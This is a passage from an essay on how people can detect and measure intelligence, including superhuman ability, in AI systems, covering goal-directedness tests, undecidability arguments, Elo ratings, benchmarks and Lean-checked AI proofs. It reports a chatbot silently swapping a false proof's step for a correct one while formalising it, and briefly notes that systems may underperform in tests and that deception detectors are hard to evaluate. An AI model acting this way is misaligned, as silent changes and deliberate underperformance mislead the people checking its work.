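A test reveals only abilities that somebody thought to test. Schneider notes that larger language models have shown abilities that were absent, or undetected, in earlier versions. Suppose the port program learns that shipping companies in financial trouble pay late for tugs and cut their crews' overtime. It then gives their ships less convenient berths, because such companies often cancel. In effect it is forecasting bankruptcies, perhaps better than any bank, but the port tests it only on waiting times. The staff know that the program is intelligent, but they regard its treatment of these companies as a quirk.

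Systems that learn without human examples also weaken the reply, but only slightly. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by starting from completely random play, as Hassabis describes. A system that learned this way in a less familiar setting might share no language with people, who would then have one less way to find out what it could do. But people would still have built it for a purpose and would still be measuring its results.

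Schneider suspects governments may be building secret "shadow megasystems" that draw on data from public AI services. The people who run such a system would presumably recognise its abilities, but everyone else might see only its effects and attribute them to good intelligence work or luck.

The reply is weakest against collectives, because a collective can form without anyone designing it. Schneider describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI systems playing hide-and-seek began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The researchers noticed because they were watching one small simulated world. On the internet, systems from competing companies affect one another, and no company is responsible for the overall result.

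Suppose five neighbouring ports each buy a scheduling program, and each program reads the waiting times that the other four publish. When a storm closes one port, the other programs slow some ships down and bring others forward, and the total wait along the coast hardly rises, although none of the programs has the coast's total as its goal. Each port's managers test their own program and conclude that it is a good berth scheduler, while the shipping companies attribute the result to a healthy market. Someone could test the coast as a whole by hiding the published times for a few weeks and measuring how much longer ships waited in the next storm. But all five ports would have to agree to the experiment, and their managers already think they know what their programs do.

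## Is there a test that would detect any kind of intelligence?

Hiding the waiting times would test for intelligence only along one coast, and only if somebody already suspected it was there. A general test would have to work on anything, including a system whose goals and senses nobody knows. The best candidates check whether a thing is easier to predict if we assume that it wants something. They work fairly well when testers can change the system's surroundings and see how it responds, and much less well when testers can only watch. The theorem behind some researchers' claim that a general test is mathematically impossible rules out much less than they suggest.

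### Treating a thing as if it wanted something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the "physical stance" works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the "intentional stance" assumes that it has beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. Dennett thought people were justified in taking the intentional stance whenever it helped them predict.

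*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws directly predict the curve a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. At the other extreme is one of AlphaGo's networks, which picks a move by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

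On this view, even if the port's auditor is right that the program is a mechanism, the harbour master isn't necessarily wrong to say that it wants short waits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's position as roughly that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, so observers can only say how well the description fits.

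*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour is not enough, because a thermostat merely reacts and has no internal process for weighing alternatives. It adds that outside conditions can make a system perform below its competence. This is a good reason to observe a system under several conditions, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong evidence.

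The intentional stance is easiest to use when the observer already knows what the system wants. If a dog creeps towards an empty kitchen, its owner can infer that it believes someone has left food there, because dogs want food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that people can usually guess an animal's drives and work out its beliefs from its actions, but are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Many combinations of goal and belief then fit the same action. The paper suggests that models that act more, such as those that write and run software, may be easier to interpret because their actions can contradict what they say.

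### A machine with no known purpose

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recognizing Intelligence*, asks whether someone could recognise intelligence without any idea of its goal. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming metal machine. Its cables carry large currents without resistance, and its dozens of turning gears mesh perfectly. He has no idea what the machine does, but it seems obvious to him that something intelligent made it.

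This is puzzling if intelligence means hitting a small target, because he doesn't know what the target is. He answers that very different goals involve many of the same smaller problems. For example, a machine that has to keep working needs parts that hold their shape, and metal parts do. Gears carry force from where it is generated to where it is used, whatever the force is for. An observer can therefore recognise a good solution to one of these problems without knowing the final goal.

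The evidence is strong because such solutions rarely arise by accident. If a randomly shaped wheel had a one in twenty chance of meshing with its neighbour, all twelve wheels in a row would mesh by luck about once in 200 trillion attempts.

Yudkowsky admits that this depends on the aliens' goals having some order. If they wanted something new and random at every moment, they would have no use for durable parts, and they would be as likely to make a heap of dust as a gearbox. Nobody could detect such a mind, but it could hardly achieve anything either, so this is a small gap in the test.

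Several readers objected that he was close to repeating William Paley's watchmaker argument, which held that living things, like a watch, are too well put together to be accidents and must have had a designer. Darwin showed that natural selection could produce them without a designer. One reader noted that evolution has made meshing gears and electrical generators. Meshed gears are therefore good evidence that something selected them, but they don't show whether it was an engineer or natural selection.

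A commenter on *SEQ RERUN: Recognizing Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, suggests two ways to tell whether the builders understood the machines or made them by instinct, as bees make hives and beavers make dams. Machines made by instinct should all be rather similar. An explorer could also jam one of the gears or flood the site. Builders that understood the machine would probably adapt the design, while builders that worked by instinct would be more likely to make the same one again.

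Yudkowsky's readers also disagreed about whether anyone can recognise design without knowing a lot about what nature produces. One of them compared a pile of mud with a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, which has twelve five-sided faces. An exact description of the mud would be far longer than one of the crystal, but only the crystal suggests a maker, because salt naturally forms cubes. Complexity is therefore a poor sign of intelligence. Observers need to estimate how likely the object would be to form without intelligence, and on an alien planet they might get this badly wrong.

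### Ten steps across a container yard

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that determines its response to each input, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description and compares the two probabilities.

Suppose the port's container yard is a grid, and a driverless carrier can move one square up, down, left or right at each step. A watchman sees it go ten squares to the right, straight to a stack of containers at the end of the row. He wonders whether it is faulty and moving at random, or has gone to fetch something.

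If the carrier moves at random, each step has a chance of 1/4, so the chance of these ten steps is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. If it is fetching something, the watchman doesn't know in advance which of 100 stacks it wants, so he assumes that each is equally likely. He also assumes that the carrier takes the right step nine times in ten. Ten right steps towards a particular stack then have a chance of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and he multiplies this by the 1/100 chance that the carrier wants that stack. The result is about 0.0035, which is about 3,700 times the chance under random movement.

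But he has overlooked the possibility that the steering has jammed and the carrier always goes right. A jammed carrier would have taken these ten steps with probability 1. Because the carrier could have had many other mechanical faults, he gives this one a prior probability of 0.01. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, nearly three times the figure for the goal-seeker.

If the carrier really is fetching something, watching it make the same trip again would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that its steering has jammed. Each further repeat would have a probability of 1 if the steering has jammed and 0.35 if the carrier keeps going to the same stack with an occasional slip, so it would multiply the odds of a jam relative to fetching by nearly three.

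The watchman can get stronger evidence by parking a lorry directly in front of the carrier the next night. A jammed carrier, which always goes right, would push against the lorry. The carrier instead goes up one square, right two, down one, and then right along the row to the stack. Even if jammed steering might slip free one step in a hundred, the chance of a jammed carrier taking this exact detour is only about 0.00001. For a goal-seeking carrier, the chance is about 0.07, assuming it picks at random between equally good steps. Over the two nights, the goal-seeking explanation fits the carrier's movements more than 2,000 times better than the jammed-steering explanation.

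A more complicated fault might also explain the detour. A carrier that goes right and turns when something blocks it would get round the lorry, though it would probably end up in the wrong row. The watchman could then block a different square or start the carrier from another corner. Each change either rules out a mechanical rule or forces its defender to add another clause, while the explanation "it is going to that stack" stays as short as before. This is James's test of blocking the usual route, with probabilities added. A rule with a separate entry for every possible situation, like Block's machine with its table of replies, would survive every change but be far too long to write.

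One short mechanical rule would also survive: "work out the best route to that stack and take it". It describes the carrier well as a device, but it includes the goal. Orseau and colleagues note that if computing time doesn't matter, describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the length of the description, because the description can include a program that turns goals into actions. Their comparison therefore shows which description is more useful, not that agents and devices are fundamentally different kinds of thing.

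### What happened on a real grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a yellow triangle along various paths and asked the program whether it was an agent or a device. The possible goals were the four balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, but that still allowed about 280 trillion different rules. The program began by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, then calculated

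P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent description gives to the whole path, and D is the probability that the device description gives to it. The odds in the table come from their published figures.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
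| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the balloon counted as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. The clumsy trip was longer and the balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule was even less likely to get there. This is encouraging for recognising strange intelligence, because a system can make many poor moves and still show that it has a goal.

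For random movement, the program had to choose between two descriptions, and neither fitted. A third description, in which each move has a chance of 1/4, would have beaten "device" by about 20 to 1. A tester who has left out the true explanation will still get an answer, and it may seem quite certain.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. For this same path, the program favoured "device" by about a trillion to one when it assumed that agents never change their goals, but "agent" by hundreds of trillions to one when it allowed occasional changes. The answer therefore depended on what the researchers thought an agent might do. A test of an unfamiliar system could miss its intelligence completely because of an assumption as natural as "it will stick to one goal".

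*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only on small grids, and describes experiments in more complicated settings. The method also needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to make when the goals are four balloons but may not be for a superhuman system.

### Scoring a system without knowing its goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score that doesn't require the tester to name one goal in advance. It is easiest to understand with a known goal. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other, and can smell which. The score is the average of

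log(probability of the mouse's choice if it wants cheese) − log(probability if it chooses at random)

using natural logarithms. The "wants cheese" hypothesis doesn't assume a perfect mouse. It includes mice of every level of skill, and the calculation uses the level that fits best. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always goes there scores 0.69, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0.

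A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense if the score is meant to detect goals rather than measure success, because always failing is as unlikely to happen by accident as always succeeding.

When the goal is unknown, the tester chooses a feature of the world, such as where the mouse ends up, and a computer searches for the goal involving that feature that best predicts the behaviour. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged a target region, which made it easier to reach. The score for having that region as a goal fell, because even an aimless system would often end up there. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the system kept going to the nearest part of the region and the computer could identify reaching exactly that part as the goal.

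The tester still has to decide which features to measure, and a poor choice can ruin the result. If a tester scores a language model on the text it prints, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because its behaviour always fits the goal of printing exactly that reply. If the tester leaves out the feature that the system's goal concerns, a strongly goal-directed system may get a low score. The Sussex engineers who found that their circuits had become radios would have had this problem, because none of them had thought to measure radio waves. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness.

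They also say that their score requires trials in the system's environment, not just passive observation. They suggest that deliberately changing the conditions might distinguish a system's real goals from false ones, which predict its behaviour only in familiar conditions. In the jammed steering example, the watchman's lorry made this distinction possible.

### Is goal-seeking in the eye of the beholder?

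*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just something to eat, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. A tester can always make the goal more specific, and there is no general way to tell which version is the mouse's own.

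In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave exactly alike, in which case a test based on behaviour cannot tell them apart.

A second mouse makes the problem harder. If two mice are racing for the same cheese and the first sets off in the wrong direction, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the second mouse has to consider what the first expects it to do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard say the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This matters for superhuman systems because the better a player is, the more often an observer may take its bluffs for mistakes.

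Their main conclusion, that a score only measures how well a model fits a system, seems right, and Dennett would probably have agreed. But it is a bigger problem for identifying the goal than for detecting that there is one. The watchman can't tell whether the carrier's goal is that particular stack, any container of coffee, or whatever the dispatcher last asked for. Each of these goals explains the detour round the lorry far better than random movement or jammed steering. He would need to know the goal much more precisely to predict what the carrier will do if somebody moves the coffee.

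### Does mathematics rule out a general test?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) raises a more drastic objection. It claims that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because no general procedure can decide whether a machine is intelligent. The claim is based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem is about programs, formalised as Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Anything an ordinary program can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. The theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

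The proof uses Turing's earlier result that no program can always work out whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program doubles numbers. For any program P, we could write a new program that takes a number, runs P, and then prints twice the number. The new program doubles numbers if P stops, and otherwise never prints anything. The test would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no test can do this for every P. The same argument works for other properties, with small changes.

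Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly when they say that it covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, meaning any property that some machines have and others don't. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives a counterexample. Having exactly seven internal states is a non-trivial property, but a program can check for it by counting. The number of states is a fact about how the machine is built, and another machine could compute the same function with more states.

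### Is intelligence only a matter of answers?

Fox calls a trait "semantic" if it depends entirely on which outputs a machine gives for which inputs, and "syntactic" otherwise. He proves that no program can test every machine for a semantic trait that some machines have and others lack. He argues that this theorem applies to intelligence only if intelligence is semantic, which would mean that if one machine is intelligent, every other machine that computes the same function is too.

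He thinks intelligence is probably syntactic because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT gave the same replies as it does now but took a year over each one, he argues, people would probably think it less intelligent. Engineers can slow any program down as much as they like, without changing its answers, by adding pointless loops. If a machine has to answer within some time limit to count as intelligent, then every intelligent machine has slower versions that give the same answers but are not intelligent. In that case, intelligence is not a semantic trait, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

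Fox's argument assumes that some machines are intelligent and some are not, and it relies on the time limit, which he offers as a conjecture. Someone who thinks a very slow genius is still a genius can reject that limit, in which case the theorem does apply. Fox also warns that a trait can be syntactic and still be undecidable, meaning that no program can always test for it correctly. An example is having an even number of states and stopping on every input. He also shows that no program can test every machine for a syntactic trait that consists of a semantic trait plus a limited number of extra machines. He concludes that without a precise definition of intelligence, nobody has proved that a general test is possible or that it is impossible.

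Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't prove a perfect test is impossible, but for some definitions of intelligence a different argument does. Suppose intelligence means answering questions of every length sensibly and within a time limit. Given a fast machine that does this, and any program P, we can build a new machine that first runs P for n steps when it receives a question n letters long. It then prints gibberish if P has stopped, and answers sensibly if it hasn't. The new machine is also fast, and it is intelligent exactly when P never stops. A perfect test for intelligence could therefore be used to work out whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

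That definition is unreasonably strict, because no person could answer a question a billion letters long. If people care only about questions up to a certain length, and answers within a certain time, the number of cases is finite, and a tester could in principle try them all. In practice there would be far too many, so the tester has to try a sample and might miss something. Examiners have the same problem with human candidates, and it has nothing to do with undecidability.

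### Settling programs one at a time

Even when Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no program can check whether every program adds correctly, but engineers know that their calculators do.

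The "busy beaver" problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how far people can get by dealing with particular programs. It concerns all the Turing machines with two symbols and a given number of states, n, each started on a blank tape. Some stop and some run for ever. The busy beaver number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping. Anyone who knows S(5) can find out whether any of these five-state machines ever stops by running it for that many steps, because if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Turing's result implies that no program can calculate S(n) for every n.

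In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The following year, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that eventually stops. Alfonseca and colleagues used five-state machines to show how little people know about even very simple machines, since about 40 of the five-state ones seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved it.

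*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of them without academic posts, settled the question in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write the rules of a five-state machine, but many are duplicates or contain rules that the machine never uses. Removing these left 181,385,789 machines. The group wrote programs called "deciders", each of which could determine whether the machines in a large family ever stop. For example, a machine that gets into a repeating cycle will never stop. For less regular machines, most deciders looked for a set of situations that the machine could never leave and in which it never stopped.

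All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, so people had to prove separately that each would run for ever. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, so nobody could have found the loop by running it step by step. A contributor known only as mxdys then put the whole argument into Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which confirmed that S(5) is 47,176,870.

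The group has not been able to do the same with six states. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down to a whole number each time. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine stops only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and by a rough estimate the chance that the machine will ever stop is less than one in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that it won't, and the problem resembles some that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

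Blanchard and colleagues call it "probvious" that Antihydra runs for ever, meaning obvious on the basis of probability. They admit that such arguments can go wrong, since a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will stop when it provably doesn't. People's judgements about intelligence are nearly always probabilistic too. The watchman has odds of more than 2,000 to 1 that the carrier is going to that stack, but he hasn't proved it, and a mechanical fault he hasn't thought of might explain both nights equally well. To find out, he would have to think of a change to the yard that he hasn't tried.

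## How can people judge an ability greater than their own?

The harbour master knows that the port program is intelligent, but she cannot say how much better than her it is. She could judge it by its results, check answers that she could not have found herself, or try to learn enough from the program to follow what it does. These methods have worked very well in chess and mathematics, but they work much less well where nobody knows what a right answer would look like.

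### Predicting the win but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, ran into this problem when he tried to write about characters far more intelligent than himself. An author who knew exactly what such a character would do would have to be just as intelligent. Similarly, a chess spectator who could predict Garry Kasparov's every move could play those moves, and would be as good as Kasparov.

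In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that a spectator can't predict Kasparov's moves but can be almost certain that he will beat a club player. This is unusual, because people normally predict where something will end up by predicting how it gets there, as they do with a falling stone.

Yudkowsky then imagines replacing Kasparov with someone who picks each move at random, using the odds the spectator gives for Kasparov's moves. If the spectator thinks there is a 30% chance that Kasparov will take the knight, the replacement takes it 30% of the time. The spectator is just as unsure about the replacement's next move as about Kasparov's, but expects the replacement to lose. So believing that Kasparov is a great player means expecting him to win, even without knowing which moves he will make.

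An observer can test a belief about a system's results without understanding its individual choices. A harbour master who doesn't know which ship a scheduling program will bring in first tonight can still predict that the average wait will be short, then check whether she was right.

### Ratings for players nobody can follow

Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It uses only the results of games, so whoever calculates the ratings need not understand a single move. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

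E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical setting, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

Chess ratings can extend far above the best human's. Suppose program A is rated 400 points above the world champion, B 400 above A, and C 400 above B. In 100 games against the champion, B would score about 99 and C about 99.9, so those games would hardly distinguish them. If B and C play each other, C should score about 91%, and the difference will soon be obvious. Manheim says in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that people know how good chess programs are by having them play each other. A grandmaster who played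 against them could not necessarily tell a slightly superhuman program from a vastly superhuman one.

An Elo rating measures how reliably a player wins, not by how much. The port program won 98 of its 100 simulated weeks against the best human schedulers, a lead of about 680 points. The lead would be the same whether the program saved each ship an hour or ten seconds. The harbour master therefore can't use the rating to judge whether a better program could reduce the average wait from four hours to two.

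A single number also can't show that players beat each other in a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can end up with the same rating, which wrongly predicts even games between them. Something similar has happened in Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a program they had trained to exploit the weaknesses of the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the new program.

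The most serious limitation of Elo ratings is that they need a contest with a clear winner. They work for chess because the rules determine who has won, but no such rules exist for comparing two pension reforms.

### Tests with a ceiling

Where there is no opponent, testers usually give systems a fixed set of problems, which works until a system solves nearly all of them. The research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

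A saturated test can hide a very large difference between models. Suppose one model answers 99% of questions of a certain kind correctly and another answers 99.99%. The first makes a hundred times as many mistakes, but it still has about a 60% chance of full marks on a test of 50 questions. Scores can also mislead because a system may perform below its ability in a test.

METR measures AI models on a scale with no upper limit. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

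Testers can raise this limit by adding longer tasks, but someone has to measure or guess how long people take to do them. Each human trial of a month-long task takes a month of a specialist's time. Tasks that no person could ever finish can't be placed on the scale, because there is no human time to assign them.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. But anyone told the answer is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but with the best published methods, today's computers could not recover the primes from the result in a human lifetime. If a system repeatedly recovered primes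 of this size, people would know it could do something they couldn't, even if they had no idea how.

Not every claim about an answer is this easy to check. The harbour master can confirm that a schedule gives an average wait of four hours by averaging the waits. But to confirm that no schedule would do better, she would need to rule out every alternative, which could be much harder than making the schedule.

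Mathematicians can check some very difficult claims with a program called Lean. A proof in ordinary language leaves out many small steps, and a reader has to judge whether each stated step follows. If the proof is written in Lean's language, it is precise enough for a computer to check every step. People still have to make sure that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what they think it means, but they don't have to follow the proof.

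### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the proofs themselves.

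A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

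Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof.

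Some experts could not follow the manuscripts at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction shows that the mathematics is wrong, because a judge who cannot follow a proof may reject it whether or not it is correct.

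When the answers are hundreds of long proofs, checking them is no longer easier than producing them. If one specialist spent two weeks on each manuscript, checking them all would take nearly 28 years. OpenAI says that producing the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Even if every manuscript were correct, the total would be a poor measure of the model's ability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help people see the limits of its ability.

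### What does a checked proof establish?

A successful Lean check shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying paper proves it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the new one equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

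Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company announced in September. For example, one estimate in the paper requires information about four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

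The clearest case of a proof that people can trust before they understand it is that of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs in case one had a fault.

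Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that he did not publish a conventional paper. It also reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival proof of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. The machine's proof was far longer but took much less time to check, because checking it did not require anyone to read it.

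Alpöge's proof also settled one of the most prominent claims among the 722 manuscripts. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain numbers, the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (Norton, 2026), one of OpenAI's manuscripts contained a claimed proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and another contained an argument for a weaker limit of 11/12. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed by late October that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. If every real part is 1/2, both limits hold, but the manuscripts' own arguments could still contain mistakes.

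People can also agree that a proof is correct but disagree about what it means. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved, in a 1,147-page manuscript, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It described some related material as completing the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. The proof assistant Lean can check the construction, but physicists have to decide whether it describes the physics that OpenAI says it does.

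A correct answer does not show that the system discovered it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the site's owner, Thomas Bloom, listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. Checking the solutions would not have exposed the mistake, because the mathematics was correct.

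### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn enough from a superior system to follow part of what it does. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and then wrote a companion paper explaining it. Afterwards, they could judge the idea as well as the result.

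An experiment in which four grandmasters studied ideas from the chess program AlphaZero shows how far people can judge an ability greater than their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for "concepts", meaning patterns in its internal numbers that went with a particular kind of plan. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns from human games did.

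They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept. In the first phase, the grandmasters said what they would play in each position. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's preferred move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase. The study reports percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

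| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one of the positions, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing, and planned to retreat the bishop afterwards. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. The detour weakens the opposing king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. In one line, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained why it worked.

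Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one position, which could easily be luck. All four had the lessons, so nobody knows how much they would have improved with practice alone, and the later positions may have been easier. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the third phase the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose something else, which counted as wrong. So they may have learned more than their scores show.

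"Correct" here meant the move AlphaZero chose. That standard is reasonable only because AlphaZero's results had already shown that it was stronger than any human. Without those results, the same lessons could have taught the players a bad habit. Because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn, the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

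### When nobody has the right answer

Manheim argues that superhuman ability may be impossible to measure in many fields, because testers need a standard of correctness, which usually comes from people. If grandmasters had kept grading chess programs' moves by hand, their grades would have been useful for decades. But once the programs played better than they did, the grandmasters would have marked down good moves they didn't understand.

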